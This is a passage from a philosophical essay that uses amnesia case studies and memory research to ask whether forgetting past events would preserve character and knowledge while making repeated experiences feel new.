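Findings like these have led many psychologists to place memories on a continuum from general facts to unique events. *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* objects that a single line mixes up the several dimensions on which memories differ. For example, by one common rule an episode must last no longer than a day, so a woman's vivid memory of giving birth does not count as episodic if her labour lasted more than 24 hours. Rubin (2021) likewise replaces the two-way division with three independent dimensions.

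These disputes matter to somebody choosing what to forget, because an instruction to remove "memories of events" leaves unclear whether she should keep her memory of how Sundays usually went at her grandmother's house. If memories of repeated events are lost along with memories of single events, as they tend to be in amnesia, she will lose more of her past than the proposal's defenders seem to have intended.

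### The same regions for both

Tanguay and colleagues compared memories that differed in vividness and personal importance as well as in kind. Tibon and colleagues tried to match the two kinds of retrieval more closely. They showed 40 people company logos and asked them to recall a brand name for each. In the semantic task, the right answer was the real brand, which people might know from ordinary life. In the episodic task, it was a different brand that the researchers had paired with the logo in an earlier study session. The team preregistered its prediction that successful recall would involve different brain regions in the two tasks.

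It found no such difference in the networks chosen beforehand. The data were about 13 times more probable if there was no difference than if the prediction was right. It also compared fine patterns of activity, which might reveal differences in content that average activity would hide, and the evidence again favoured no difference. Even the anterior temporal lobe, where semantic dementia begins, was equally involved in both tasks. Exploring 120 pairs of smaller regions revealed only two convincing differences, both involving an area of the right frontal lobe that may help people check what they have retrieved.

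These results are hard to reconcile with the patients' cases, as Tibon and colleagues acknowledge. This may be because scans show which regions are active during recall, while injuries show which ones recall requires. Two memories might also use the same regions for retrieval but depend on different connections within them. And learning to pair a logo with the wrong brand is an event with so little detail that a participant could come to know the pairing almost as a fact, with little sense of reliving the study session. The experiment is good evidence against two wholly separate sets of brain regions, but it doesn't settle whether a person could lose one kind of memory and keep the other.

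### How events become general knowledge

The best-known account of how memories of events become factual knowledge is the theory of *complementary learning systems*, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published in 1995. They proposed that the brain needs one kind of learning to remember individual events and another to extract what many events have in common, because a single kind cannot do both well. A system that changes a great deal after each event can remember that event, but it may overwrite what it learned before. A system can learn what many events have in common by changing very little each time, but then it cannot remember a single event such as yesterday's lunch.

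On their theory the process goes roughly as follows:

1. An event produces activity across the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as the person sees, hears and understands what is going on.
2. The hippocampus quickly stores a record that links these pieces of activity and keeps them distinct from similar events.
3. Later, during rest or sleep or when something reminds the person of the event, the hippocampus reactivates part of the original pattern in the cortex.
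4. Each reactivation slightly changes the connections in the cortex. Because reactivations of many different events are mixed together, features that recur build up and accidental ones tend to cancel out.
5. Eventually the cortex can supply the general knowledge without help from the hippocampus.

This explains how K.C. could have kept facts he originally learned through events. It fits the children less well, because their hippocampi were damaged before most of their schooling. Perhaps the cortex can also learn slowly from repeated exposure without the hippocampus, or perhaps the tissue that remained was enough.

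Researchers disagree about whether old memories of events, like those of facts, become independent of the hippocampus. On the standard theory of consolidation, both do, as the cortex gradually takes them over. Steinvorth and colleagues (2005) contrast this with *multiple trace theory*, whose supporters hold that only memories of facts become independent, and that recollecting an event always requires the hippocampus and neighbouring regions, however old the memory is. K.C. lost memories of events from his whole life, as multiple trace theory predicts, but his brain damage was too widespread for his case to settle the matter, and researchers have never agreed on how many old memories H.M. lost.

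Of the two theories, multiple trace theory is more favorable to the forgetting proposal. If detailed recollection always depends on the hippocampus, removing the records there might leave the general knowledge in the cortex untouched. But if the cortex also comes to hold old events in detail, removing them would require altering the same tissue that holds the facts.

### Forty dinners with a friend

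Suppose our playgoer has had dinner forty times with the friend who sat next to her at *Hamlet*. She knows that he is usually late, is generous, and dislikes talking about his work. She never set out to learn most of this.

A toy version of slow learning shows how such knowledge could build up. Let *p* be how strongly she expects him to be late, from 0 to 1. After each dinner, let *x* be 1 if he was late and 0 if he was on time, and let *p* move a small fraction *a* of the way towards *x*:

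new *p* = *p* + *a*(*x* − *p*)

If *a* is 0.05, the latest dinner contributes 5 per cent of her present expectation and the first of the forty less than 1 per cent. All forty together contribute about 87 per cent, and the rest comes from whatever she assumed about people before she met him. A real brain is far more complicated, and a dinner she often thinks back to might count several times over, but no single ordinary dinner matters much.

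If her memory of the twelfth dinner is deleted, she can no longer recall what they ate or the story he told about his sister. But *p* does not change, because erasing the record of an event does not erase what she has already learned from it. Undoing the learning would be a separate operation, which the forgetting proposal does not call for. If somebody undid the learning from all forty dinners, she would know little more about her friend than about a stranger.

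She might still lose a useful fact along with her memory of the twelfth dinner. If he mentioned his walnut allergy only then, and she never thought of it again, her cortex may have had too little chance to learn it. The fact might survive anyway, since Renoult and Rugg cite experiments in which people learned new concepts from a single exposure. The risk is also greater if a memory is deleted the next morning, after only one night to influence what she knows, than if it fades after fifty years. Gradual fading is therefore much safer for her knowledge than a full wipe, which would also remove last week's events.

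If she forgot all forty dinners, she would probably keep her general impression of him. She would also know that they used to have dinner together, much as K.C. knew about the cottage. She would lose the scenes, very likely including her composite picture of a typical evening at their usual table, though she could still make a good guess at what one was like. Zoellner, Heinen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toaster in the Bathroom*, describe somebody who cannot remember last Wednesday's breakfast and confidently names what she usually eats. People fill gaps in this way even when they do remember an event, so some of what she seemed to recollect about the dinners may have been general knowledge.

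More seriously, she could no longer reconsider her opinion of him. Suppose she has concluded that he is short-tempered, and then learns that he spent one difficult year nursing his dying mother. If she remembered the dinners, she could notice that nearly all his sharp remarks came from that year and decide that he is a patient man after all. Without those memories, she has only her conclusion and can't tell how many of the bad evenings the new information explains, even if she believes it and wants to be fair to him.

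## Whether values and personality survive the loss of remembered events

A person who forgot the events of her life but kept her skills and knowledge could still become a different sort of person. Whether forgetting would change her this way depends partly on what "keeping her character" means, since people use the phrase for several things, and a person can keep some of them while losing others.

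Suppose our playgoer is honest. She might go on telling the truth, knowing that she is honest, believing that honesty matters, and knowing why it matters to her, perhaps because her family once lost its home through her father's lie. She could have some of these without the others. She might believe that honesty matters even on a day when she lies. A man can behave patiently for years while believing that he has a short temper, and most people have some convictions whose origin they could not explain. The forgetting proposal clearly requires her conduct and values to last, but it probably does not require her self-knowledge. It is harder to say whether she also needs to know her reasons.

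### Conduct after a brain injury

H.M. seems to have remained much the same man after his operation. The neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for decades, wrote that he had "beliefs, desires and values that are always present", according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018). She found him courteous and strict about right and wrong in his own behaviour. He told her he was glad that what his surgeon had learned from him had helped other people. These are one researcher's impressions, though, and nobody thoroughly tested how he made decisions involving his values.

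K.C.'s personality changed after his motorcycle accident. He and others described him as an extroverted thrill-seeker before it, but *Memory as Social Glue* reports that he became tranquil and reserved afterwards. He was friendly and polite but rarely started a conversation. A neurological examination five years after the accident noted marked apathy and general indifference. His memory loss may not have caused these changes, because the accident also damaged parts of his brain involved in emotion, including the amygdala, and brain injuries often change people's personalities without affecting their memories.

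Patients with narrower damage are more informative. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, studied five men who had lost hippocampal tissue on both sides to an autoimmune inflammation of the brain. Scans showed no significant loss elsewhere. A close relative of each man rated his personality before and after the illness on seven-point scales. By these ratings, the men had on average become more easily overwhelmed (by 2.4 points) and more dependent on others (by 2.0). They also had less stamina and initiative and were more withdrawn (by 1.8 points each). The men themselves mostly said they were now more emotional and more nervous in company.

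This is weak evidence that losing episodic memory changes how people behave. The relatives judged the men's earlier personalities from memory, and nobody rated healthy men for comparison. McCormick and colleagues also point out that a man may lack initiative because he cannot remember what he meant to do. He might also avoid parties because he expects to forget whom he has met. These problems come from forgetting recent events, which a person in Belshaw's moving envelope would remember well.

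### Knowing one's own traits

Researchers have studied self-knowledge in amnesia more closely than conduct. More than ten years after K.C.'s accident, Tulving twice asked him which adjectives from a list described him, and asked his mother to rate him too. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996), in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, report that his two sets of answers agreed 78 per cent of the time and that his answers agreed with his mother's 73 per cent of the time. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often any mother and son would agree, since most people accept flattering descriptions of themselves and their children. But K.C.'s answers matched his mother's view of his personality after the accident, not before it, so he had apparently learned what he was now like without being able to recall anything he had done.

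Klein and his co-authors examined a student, W.J., whose amnesia was temporary, so they could compare her during and after it. She was 18 and had just begun her second term at college when she fell and hit her head. Five days later, she could not recall any events from the previous six or seven months, although she knew which classes she had taken and the names of her friends. The researchers gave her 24 cue words and asked for a memory from the past six months for each. She produced none, whereas three other students produced memories for 96 per cent of the cues.

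At that point, W.J. rated how well 80 adjectives had described her since she came to college, and she repeated the ratings four weeks later, when her memories had returned. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For two women without amnesia, the figure was 0.78. Her first ratings also correlated at 0.65 with her boyfriend's ratings of her, the same as in the comparison couples. She accepted 19 unflattering descriptions, such as "boring", and rejected 8 flattering ones, so she was not simply flattering herself.

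She might have been describing herself as she was in high school, a time she could still partly remember. To check this, the researchers also asked her, while she was amnesic, to rate her high-school self. Those ratings correlated at only 0.53 with her later description of herself at college. This suggests that she knew something about how college had changed her, but the difference between 0.53 and 0.74 only just reached statistical significance on a one-tailed test, which is the more lenient kind. Also, the forgetting proposal would remove memories altogether, whereas hers came back. They must therefore still have been in her brain when she could not recall them, and may have influenced her answers without her noticing.

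The case of D.B. avoids both difficulties. At 79, he could not recall anything he had ever done or experienced, because a cardiac arrest had deprived his brain of oxygen. Klein (2014) reports in *Sameness and the self* that D.B.'s ratings of his own traits were consistent over two sessions and agreed with how his daughter, with whom he lived, rated him. Yet he could not accurately describe her traits, and he had lost many facts about himself, including his birth year and his childhood friends' names. Klein concludes that the brain stores knowledge of one's own traits separately from other facts, and that this knowledge is unusually resistant to damage.

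In *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*, Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016) suggest that D.B. may have rated himself accurately without consulting stored knowledge. Asked whether he was independent, he could have imagined facing a problem and noticed whether his first impulse was to solve it himself or ask for help. This would explain why he could describe himself but not his daughter, whose impulses he could not feel. Nobody has tested the idea directly in people with amnesia. If it is right, accurate ratings are weaker evidence that self-knowledge survives amnesia but better evidence that the traits themselves do, because D.B.'s answers would have come from impulses he still had.

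Recordings of brain activity give Klein's view some support. Tanguay, Johnen and colleagues (2021), in *The ERP correlates of self-knowledge in ageing*, measured electrical responses in 28 young and 26 older adults. In the young adults, a response associated with recollecting events differed depending on whether they were judging their own traits, judging the traits of groups of people, or recognising words they had seen earlier. These differences were less clear in the older adults. In the team's earlier work with young people, the response was stronger when participants considered their past or future traits than when they considered their present ones. So a person who forgot her past might find it easier to describe her present traits than to say how she has changed.

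Some people with amnesia have an outdated picture of themselves. *Who Are You?* (2021) describes seven people who could no longer form new memories after damage to the inner temporal lobes. They rated their own personalities repeatedly over a year, and their answers stayed stable. Their answers differed from their caregivers' ratings of their current personalities, but were closer to the caregivers' ratings of what they had been like before the injury. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, likewise described herself as the person her family remembered from before her illness.

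*Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* explains why K.C. could revise his view of himself when K.R. could not. On this model, people store summaries of their traits as facts, so revising them requires learning new facts but not recollecting events. K.R. had largely lost the ability to learn new facts. K.C. could still learn them, though slowly, and he'd had more than a decade to notice that he was now a quiet man. Someone in the moving envelope would learn facts normally, so she should be able to keep her view of herself up to date as easily as anybody else.

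Two people who had lost their past, like the person in the proposal, provide less encouraging evidence. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of S.G., who had lost old memories after his brain was starved of oxygen. He was less certain than healthy people about his own traits. Most people also remember adjectives better after considering whether the words describe them than after considering whether they describe someone else, but S.G. did not. Rathbone and colleagues studied J.H., who for six years could not recall anything that had happened to him between childhood and the age of 53, and whose self-knowledge also suffered. His amnesia was psychogenic, meaning that it had a psychological rather than a physical cause, and his memories returned after hypnotherapy. Whatever distress caused the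 amnesia could have disturbed his self-knowledge directly. That explanation fits S.G. less well, because his amnesia had a physical cause. Still, people can be unsure of their traits without losing them, and a shy man who doubts that he is shy may be just as quiet at parties.

### Moral judgement and choices about the future

A person's values are harder to test than her opinion of herself, and researchers have mostly used invented dilemmas. McCormick and colleagues gave their five patients and eleven healthy men 50 short scenarios. In 13 of these, a strong feeling conflicted with a greater good. In one, the captain of a damaged submarine can save his crew only by shooting an injured sailor who will die anyway. The healthy men accepted such acts 65 per cent of the time, and the patients 34 per cent.

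The patients had not become generally confused or callous. They answered much as the healthy men did when the dilemmas were less personal, such as whether to keep the cash from a rich man's lost wallet. None of them would do something terrible for a selfish reason, such as leaving a bleeding hiker by the road to protect a car's leather seats. They differed from the healthy men when they had to weigh one serious consideration against another. Most patients said they had answered from gut feeling and had not pictured the hardest scenes in special detail, while the healthy men had pictured them vividly and thought about who would live as a result. McCormick and colleagues believe that because the patients had difficulty visualising the consequences, nothing counteracted their horror at killing.

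If so, the patients may have kept their values but lost a way of applying them. Nobody had given these men the test before they fell ill, so they may also have always been more reluctant to sacrifice one person for several. Damage to the hippocampus tends to remove the ability to imagine scenes along with memories of events, but the forgetting proposal would leave that ability in place.

Other researchers have found less disturbance. Healthy people are more likely to refuse to sacrifice somebody when they vividly imagine themselves in the situation, an observation that Craver, Keven and colleagues (2016) took as their starting point in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*. People with episodic amnesia could also make moral judgements, and vivid, personal descriptions swayed them in the same way. The results may differ from those of other studies only because of who took part, since each experiment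 had few patients and their amnesia had different causes. Patients with hippocampal damage also seem to judge other people readily. According to the 2018 review of hippocampal and prefrontal damage, they lowered their opinion of a person's character even more than healthy people did when they learned that he had done something wrong, while people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, hardly changed theirs.

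Patience and prudence are also part of character, and K.C. seems to have kept them even though he could not imagine his own future. In 2012, Donna Kwan, Carl Craver, Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues offered him imaginary choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. Most people will give up some money to avoid a wait, and the amount is a measure of their impatience. K.C.'s choices fell within the range of healthy people's, so he apparently did not need to picture himself spending the money to think it worth waiting for. Craver, a philosopher, complains in Washington University's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’* that people claim these patients are stuck in time without having tested what they know about it.

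### Likes and dislikes without a history

The patients described so far had formed their values before they lost their memories. Researchers have also tested whether people with amnesia can come to like or dislike something because of events they do not remember. In 1985, Marcia Johnson, Jung Kim and Gail Risse played unfamiliar Korean melodies to people with Korsakoff's syndrome. The patients later preferred these melodies to new ones, much as healthy people did, though they were poor at recognising which ones they had heard. The researchers also showed them photographs of two men, with life stories that made one seem good and the other bad. Some weeks later, the patients recalled very little of the stories, but most still preferred the man described as good.

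Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio reported a more lifelike experiment in 1993. Their patient, known as Boswell, had lost the hippocampus and amygdala on both sides of his brain to an infection and could not learn to recognise anybody new. Over several days, one member of staff was always kind to him, another was neutral, and a third was unpleasant. Boswell could not say afterwards that he had met any of them. When shown their photographs beside those of strangers and asked whom he would go to for a favour, he tended to choose the kind one and avoid the unpleasant one.

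Matthew Lieberman and colleagues (2001) studied how people's opinions shift after a choice. People with amnesia ranked a set of art prints, chose between pairs of them, and then ranked them all again. The prints they chose moved up and the ones they rejected moved down, as happens with healthy people, although the patients could not remember which ones they had chosen. Keith Chen and Jane Risen later pointed out a flaw in this kind of experiment. A single ranking is only a rough measure of what a person likes. Someone who chooses a print they had ranked low probably liked it more than the ranking showed, so it will tend to rise the second time even if their taste has not changed. Lieberman's experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the other two.

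These results make it much less likely that a person's attachments depend on recalling what produced them, although liking a tune is very different from caring about justice. A woman who forgot how her husband had looked after her during an illness might well go on trusting him. She might also go on distrusting a neighbour after forgetting the quarrel that caused it, which would be less welcome because no apology could clearly address her grudge.

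### What relatives notice

People who live with a patient are well placed to notice whether his character has lasted. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, which often changes how people behave towards others before it seriously affects their memory; Alzheimer's disease, which usually begins with memory loss; or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly destroys the ability to move. The relatives described the patients' symptoms and said how far each patient still seemed to be the same person.

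Relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest change in the patients' identity. Across the three diseases, a decline in moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, best predicted such a change. Memory loss had no measurable effect of its own. Patients who seemed to have become someone else also had worse relationships with the relatives who cared for them.

*Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (2026) compares 26 people with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. All three groups still knew moral rules and could judge impersonal cases, but those with frontotemporal dementia had trouble with quick, emotional moral judgements. So people with Alzheimer's disease can lose many memories before their moral responses noticeably change.

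Healthy people give similar answers about imaginary cases. In an experiment described in *The moral self and moral duties*, participants imagined that they could save at most one of two patients, one with their partner's brain in a stranger's body and the other with a stranger's brain in their partner's body. When the partner's mind was unchanged, 81 per cent chose the patient with the partner's brain, compared with 86 per cent when that mind had lost its memories and 67 per cent when it had lost its moral conscience. After the loss of moral conscience, 23 per cent would save neither patient, compared with 5 per cent after memory loss.

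These judgements support the forgetting proposal only if morals survive the loss of memories, which Strohminger and Nichols did not set out to show. One weakness of their survey is that the same relative reported both the moral decline and the change in identity. A wife whose husband has become cruel may be expressing hurt when she says that he is no longer the man she married. She is also judging from outside. She still remembers their wedding even if he does not, and can supply some of the continuity he has lost. In a society where everybody's memories faded at the same rate, nobody could do this for anyone else. Whether a person stays the same in the sense that philosophers dispute is a separate question.

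### When nobody remembers how a value began

Williams gave a reason to doubt that character and experience can be separated. In a passage Greene quotes, he says that people who imagine an endless life without boredom overlook how a person's experiences, wishes and character are connected, "both as cause and as consequence". What happens to her shapes what she cares about, and what she cares about leads her to seek some experiences rather than others. Greene's answer to the problem of boredom leaves open whether forgetting the experiences that formed a character might weaken it.

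An experience may shape a person's values and then no longer be needed, or remembering it may help to maintain them. If a father's lie made his daughter honest, she might stay honest after forgetting the lie, or her honesty might depend partly on thinking of that day when she is tempted. The evidence from amnesia mostly favours the first possibility. Boswell's preferences lasted without recollection, and H.M. still had his values decades after his operation.

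Most patients formed their values before their injuries, but they are a fair test of the forgetting proposal, which requires a person to keep values she already has. People who have had amnesia since infancy could show whether values can form without memories of events, but someone in the moving envelope would never need to form them that way, since she would always remember recent decades. The patients may still mislead us about how stable values would be over a very long life. After 1953, H.M. retained very little of what happened to him, so he had fewer reasons than other people to change his mind. A woman who lives for centuries with a working memory would keep meeting people and suffering losses that could alter her values, so we can't infer from H.M.'s steadiness how steady she would be.

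Even if her values lasted, she might understand them less well. She could still know the reason for a value as a fact about herself ("I care about honesty because my father's lie lost us our home"), as K.C. knew that he had spent summers at a cottage. But she would find the value hard to reconsider, just as she would her opinion of her friend after forgetting their dinners.

Applying a value to a new case could become harder too. Someone can believe in loyalty without knowing how much to put up with from a disloyal friend, and people often settle such questions by comparing the case with others they have known. McCormick's healthy participants did something like this when they worked out rules during the task, for example that killing might be acceptable if the victim was already fatally wounded. The patients judged each dilemma separately, perhaps because they did not remember the earlier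 ones well enough to compare them. *Morality across time* (2026) reports studies in which people's memories of their own lives contained moral content more reliably than the futures they imagined, so remembered events may be an important source of cases to reason from.

Fifty years of memories would provide plenty of examples for everyday questions about friends and promises. The loss would be greater for values based on rare events. For example, a woman might have become a pacifist after living through a war two hundred years ago. When the next war comes, she still hates the idea of fighting, but she can't remember what she saw or compare it with the new war. She might give up her pacifism too easily because she has only a feeling to set against other people's arguments, or she might cling to it even when the new war is very different from the old one.

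The other half of Williams's connection, from character to experience, could help to keep her the same. A woman who loves the theatre will keep going, and each good evening will strengthen her taste for it. But under the proposal old experiences will also feel new, and new experiences tend to change people more than familiar ones do. Seeing *Hamlet* as if for the first time is more likely to alter her view of revenge than seeing it for the twentieth. Falling in love or losing a parent figure might also change her if it felt as though it had never happened before. The better forgetting cures boredom, the more often she will have experiences that shape character. Her character would probably change slowly as a result, which Belshaw could accept, but this is a difficulty for Greene's claim that a person could go on like this for ever with her character fixed.

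## What must be forgotten for an experience to feel new

Greene's argument for forgetting starts from the claim that repetition bores people because they remember the earlier occurrences. The case of H.M. seems to support this claim, since Scoville and Milner reported that he would read the same magazines over and over without finding their contents familiar.

But H.M. forgot both that he had read the magazines and what the articles said. The forgetting proposal would remove a reader's memory of reading a magazine last week, but he would still know what it said, because that knowledge belongs to semantic memory. If he picked it up again, he might well put it down after a page, even with no idea when he had read it.

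An experience can therefore go stale for several reasons, which depend on different kinds of memory. The table lists five of these reasons, using the example of a woman who has seen *Hamlet* too many times.

| Source of staleness | How it might strike her at the theatre | What carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Recollection | She thinks of other evenings she has spent watching this scene | Episodic memory |
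| Familiarity | She feels that she has been through this before but cannot say when | A sense of past contact that comes without details |
| Priming and habituation | She takes in the lines more easily, and they move her less | Changes in how the brain perceives and responds, with no need for conscious memory |
| Knowing the content | She knows who is hiding behind the curtain | Semantic memory |
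| Expertise | She notices nothing in the play that she has not noticed already | Semantic and procedural memory together |

Of the five, only recollection is certain to be lost when memories of events are lost. How much forgetting reduces boredom depends on how much of the boredom comes from the other four.

### Too familiar and too new

Some people feel that they are repeating experiences they have never had. *Disordered recognition memory* (Moulin, 2013) describes thirteen people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment who often felt that they had been through the present moment before. One woman of 84 wrote to the BBC to complain that everything on television was a repeat, and called a repairman to fix her set. Two others gave up almost all new activities, complaining that they had already done them.

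These cases support part of Greene's view, since new things put the patients off by seeming repetitive. But the patients had no earlier occurrences to remember. Moulin first attributed the feeling of repetition to a false sense of recollection. Tests on the larger group suggested instead that recollection worked fairly well but new things felt falsely familiar, and that the patients invented details to explain this feeling. It is still unclear whether false recollection or false familiarity made them avoid new things. By the time a patient refuses an outing, he may sincerely believe that he remembers the last one, and people with dementia often withdraw from activities for other reasons.

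Familiarity might survive a procedure that removed only recollection. Research on monkeys links it to the perirhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Monkeys normally prefer a new object to one they have just seen. According to *Role of the Primate Perirhinal Cortex in Memory and Emotional Regulation*, monkeys whose perirhinal cortex was damaged soon after birth performed well when tested ten seconds after seeing an object, but after more than thirty seconds they showed a weaker preference for novelty than other monkeys. If human familiarity also depends on this region, removing records from the hippocampus alone might leave our playgoer with a sense that she has seen the play before. Her knowledge could also make the play feel familiar, since people recognize "To be, or not to be" even when seeing it for the first time.

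A few patients have the opposite trouble. *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) describes three people with severe amnesia who repeatedly felt that they had just woken up. One man said that all his perceptions felt "immediate and novel", and he found the feeling surreal. Another said that he was lost. Newness alone clearly does not make an experience enjoyable. But these patients could not remember the last few minutes, and a person in Belshaw's moving envelope would remember them perfectly well, so we should not expect her to feel as the patients did.

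### Priming and habituation without recollection

Priming is faster or easier processing of something a person has met before, whether or not she remembers meeting it. Cave and Squire (1992), in *Intact and long-lasting repetition priming in amnesia*, asked people with amnesia to name pictures as quickly as they could. Days later, the patients named the same pictures faster than new ones mixed in with them, and a week after a single viewing they still benefited as much as healthy people did. Yet they were very poor at recognising which pictures they had seen. *Very Long-Lasting Priming in Picture Naming* reports that in healthy people, one viewing still had an effect 6 to 48 weeks later.

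So an experience can leave a trace in somebody who has no memory of it, but this trace need not make the experience stale. Priming makes things easier to take in, and the amnesic patients who had heard Korean melodies came to like them more. Priming is also fairly specific. According to *Characteristics of Long-Lasting Repetition Priming* (Cave, 1996), naming a picture of a beagle helps people less with a later picture if it shows a retriever, although the answer is "dog" both times. Any priming from one production of *Hamlet* would presumably be weaker at a new production with different actors and a different set.

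Priming does not seem to make things feel familiar either. In *Intact conceptual priming in the absence of declarative memory* (2004), five patients with amnesia studied words such as "tent" and five minutes later gave associations to related words such as "canvas". The studied words influenced their answers as much as they influenced healthy people's. But the two patients with the worst amnesia did no better than chance at telling studied words from new ones.

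Habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated, is a more obvious cause of staleness. Much of the research concerns food. As a person eats something, it becomes less pleasant compared with foods she has not been eating, which researchers call *sensory-specific satiety*. SSIB's *Ingestive Classics* describes an early study in which 32 people tasted and rated eight foods, and then four people were assigned to eat each food. The effect can be large. *Sensory specific satiety* cites an experiment in which people ate 60 per cent more when a meal had four courses instead of one. Researchers disagree about whether habituation explains all of this, since people's beliefs about a meal may also affect how much they enjoy it.

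The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls discovered the effect while recording from a monkey's brain. A neuron stopped responding to a sweet taste once the monkey was full, but responded strongly when Rolls took a peanut out of his pocket. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* places the mechanism in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, where neurons respond less to the food just eaten but still respond to others.

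Studying people with amnesia can help separate this effect from recollection. In *What Causes Humans to Begin and End a Meal* (1998), researchers gave two severely amnesic patients lunch and offered them another lunch 10 to 30 minutes after they finished. On three occasions each, both patients readily ate the second lunch and usually began a third. This looks like *renewal*, an experience becoming fresh again to somebody who has already had it.

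Higgs and colleagues (2008), in *Sensory-specific satiety is intact in amnesics who eat multiple meals*, examined amnesic patients' food preferences after eating to test whether forgetting a meal restored their liking for the food. Because the patients could not remember having eaten, they were inclined to eat several meals. But their liking for the food they had just eaten still fell relative to other foods, as it does in healthy people.

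Some patients with brain damage may accept a second lunch partly because they do not feel full, and not only because they have forgotten the first. *Hunger, Satiety, and Their Vulnerabilities* reports that when H.M. rated his hunger before and after meals for six days, his ratings stayed at about 50 on a scale of 100, while eight people in a comparison group felt fuller after eating.

Memory of a meal does affect healthy people's appetite, but mostly later. In an experiment described in *Episodic Memory and Appetite Regulation in Humans*, researchers showed people either 300 or 500 millilitres of soup, then secretly added soup to some bowls and drained it from others while people ate. Straight after the meal, people's hunger depended on how much they had eaten. Two and three hours later, it depended on how much they had seen in the bowl at the start. *Interactions between metabolic, reward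 and cognitive processes in appetite control* cites other experiments in which people snacked less after researchers strengthened their memory of a meal, and more if they had eaten the meal in front of a television.

The patients' meals refute the simplest version of premise 1, that repetition dulls an experience only when the person recollects the earlier occasion, but they are much weaker evidence about boredom over years. Rogers, Drumgoole and colleagues, in *An analysis of sensory-specific satiation*, define the effect as a "transient" loss of reward value. According to *Savoring Satiety*, dieters have tried to prolong it by eating a narrower range of foods, with inconclusive results for weight loss. Weight is a poor measure, though, of whether they had grown tired of the food. A woman who is sick of *Hamlet* after a lifetime of performances is probably experiencing something that lasts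 longer than habituation.

### Knowing the answer

Knowledge lasts longer, and people can have it without knowing where it came from. McAndrews, Glisky and Schacter (1987), in *When Priming Persists*, gave people sentences that make little sense without a key word, such as "The haystack was important because the cloth ripped", where the key word is "parachute". If participants did not find the answer within a minute, the experimenter told them. Two severely amnesic patients solved 13 per cent of the puzzles at first and 48 per cent the second time they saw them, after delays ranging from a minute to a week. They recognised none of the repeated sentences, and even after several sessions they did not remember having done the task before.

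These numbers are small. After a week, for example, the two patients solved five of eight puzzles between them. Healthy people solved more of the repeated puzzles, about 90 per cent, presumably because they could also remember being told the answers.

Squire, Frascino and colleagues, in *One-trial perceptual learning in the absence of conscious remembering*, obtained a similar result with pictures. They tested five patients with damage to the hippocampus, one of whom also had wider damage, and eleven healthy people. Participants saw 40 black-and-white pictures, so degraded that they could name only about a quarter of them. After half of the pictures they saw the clear original, and after the other half a clear picture of something else. Both groups later identified many more of the degraded pictures whose originals they had seen than of the others. For the patients, this benefit was as large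 after more than five months as after a day.

A week after showing people another set of pictures, the researchers asked them which degraded pictures they had seen before. Healthy people were right 86 per cent of the time and the patients 61 per cent. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. The patient with the worst memory was the best of the five at identifying the hidden objects.

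A puzzle like this cannot be fully new to such a person, even if she is sure she has never seen it. Some puzzles do stay new, at least for people with severe amnesia such as H.M., who never got better at his jigsaws. But someone who had solved the same jigsaw fifty times with a healthy memory would have learned it far better than he could, and she would keep that knowledge under the proposal. She might lose it over centuries of disuse, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

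Knowing the outcome spoils some experiences more than others. A riddle is almost worthless to someone who knows the answer, but a tragedy loses much less when the audience knows who dies.

### The chess player who has exhausted the game

Gorman thinks people become bored when they run out of ways to engage with something. By the fifth viewing of *The Wizard of Oz* in a row, a viewer may be so tired of Judy Garland's voice that she overlooks the symbolism and the camera work. A few months' rest may restore her interest, because she has not exhausted the film. By the hundredth viewing, she may have used up everything in it that she could care about. Gorman calls this "insurmountable boredom". In that case, forgetting the viewings will not help much, because she still knows the film too well to find anything more in it.

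Gorman imagines someone who mastered chess so thoroughly that nothing about it interested her, and who considers taking it up again a thousand years later. Nobody could play every possible game of chess, so she has exhausted only her own interest in it. Suppose she still remembers particular games, knows opening theory (the first moves, worked out in advance), recognizes patterns on the board and loves attacking play. We can imagine deleting these one at a time to see when chess would feel new again.

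If a bored chess player forgot every game she had played, along with the tournaments, the opponents and the day she finally beat her teacher, she would lose a large part of her life at the board. Her boredom would end if it came from each game reminding her of a dozen others. But if she was bored because no position surprised her any more, she would stay as bored as before, because she would keep her knowledge of chess. She could hear about her old rival's favourite trap as if for the first time, but she would probably still see it coming when he tried it.

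Next she forgets opening theory. Now she has to think from the first move, and she can find out again why taking a certain pawn is a mistake. Other players want this too, and Bobby Fischer, the former world champion, promoted a way to get it without forgetting anything: a version of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are of little use. Our player has given up years of study for the same pleasure, and she will lose games to people who kept theirs. After about a dozen moves, she will often reach a kind of position she can read at a glance, and the game will feel stale again.

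If she lost her eye for patterns, nearly everything would be new to her. She might be thrilled to discover a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. But she would be a beginner again, unable to see what is beautiful about a master's game. Losing her memories of games would probably not take away her eye for patterns, judging by how well people with amnesia learned to see hidden pictures, so somebody would have to remove it separately.

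That leaves her love of attacking play. If she lost it, she might come to enjoy slow manoeuvring, which she never had the patience for, and a whole side of the game would feel new to her even if she kept all her skill. But losing it would change what she cares about, and Greene's version of the proposal was supposed to cure her boredom without changing her character.

### Keeping knowledge or restoring novelty

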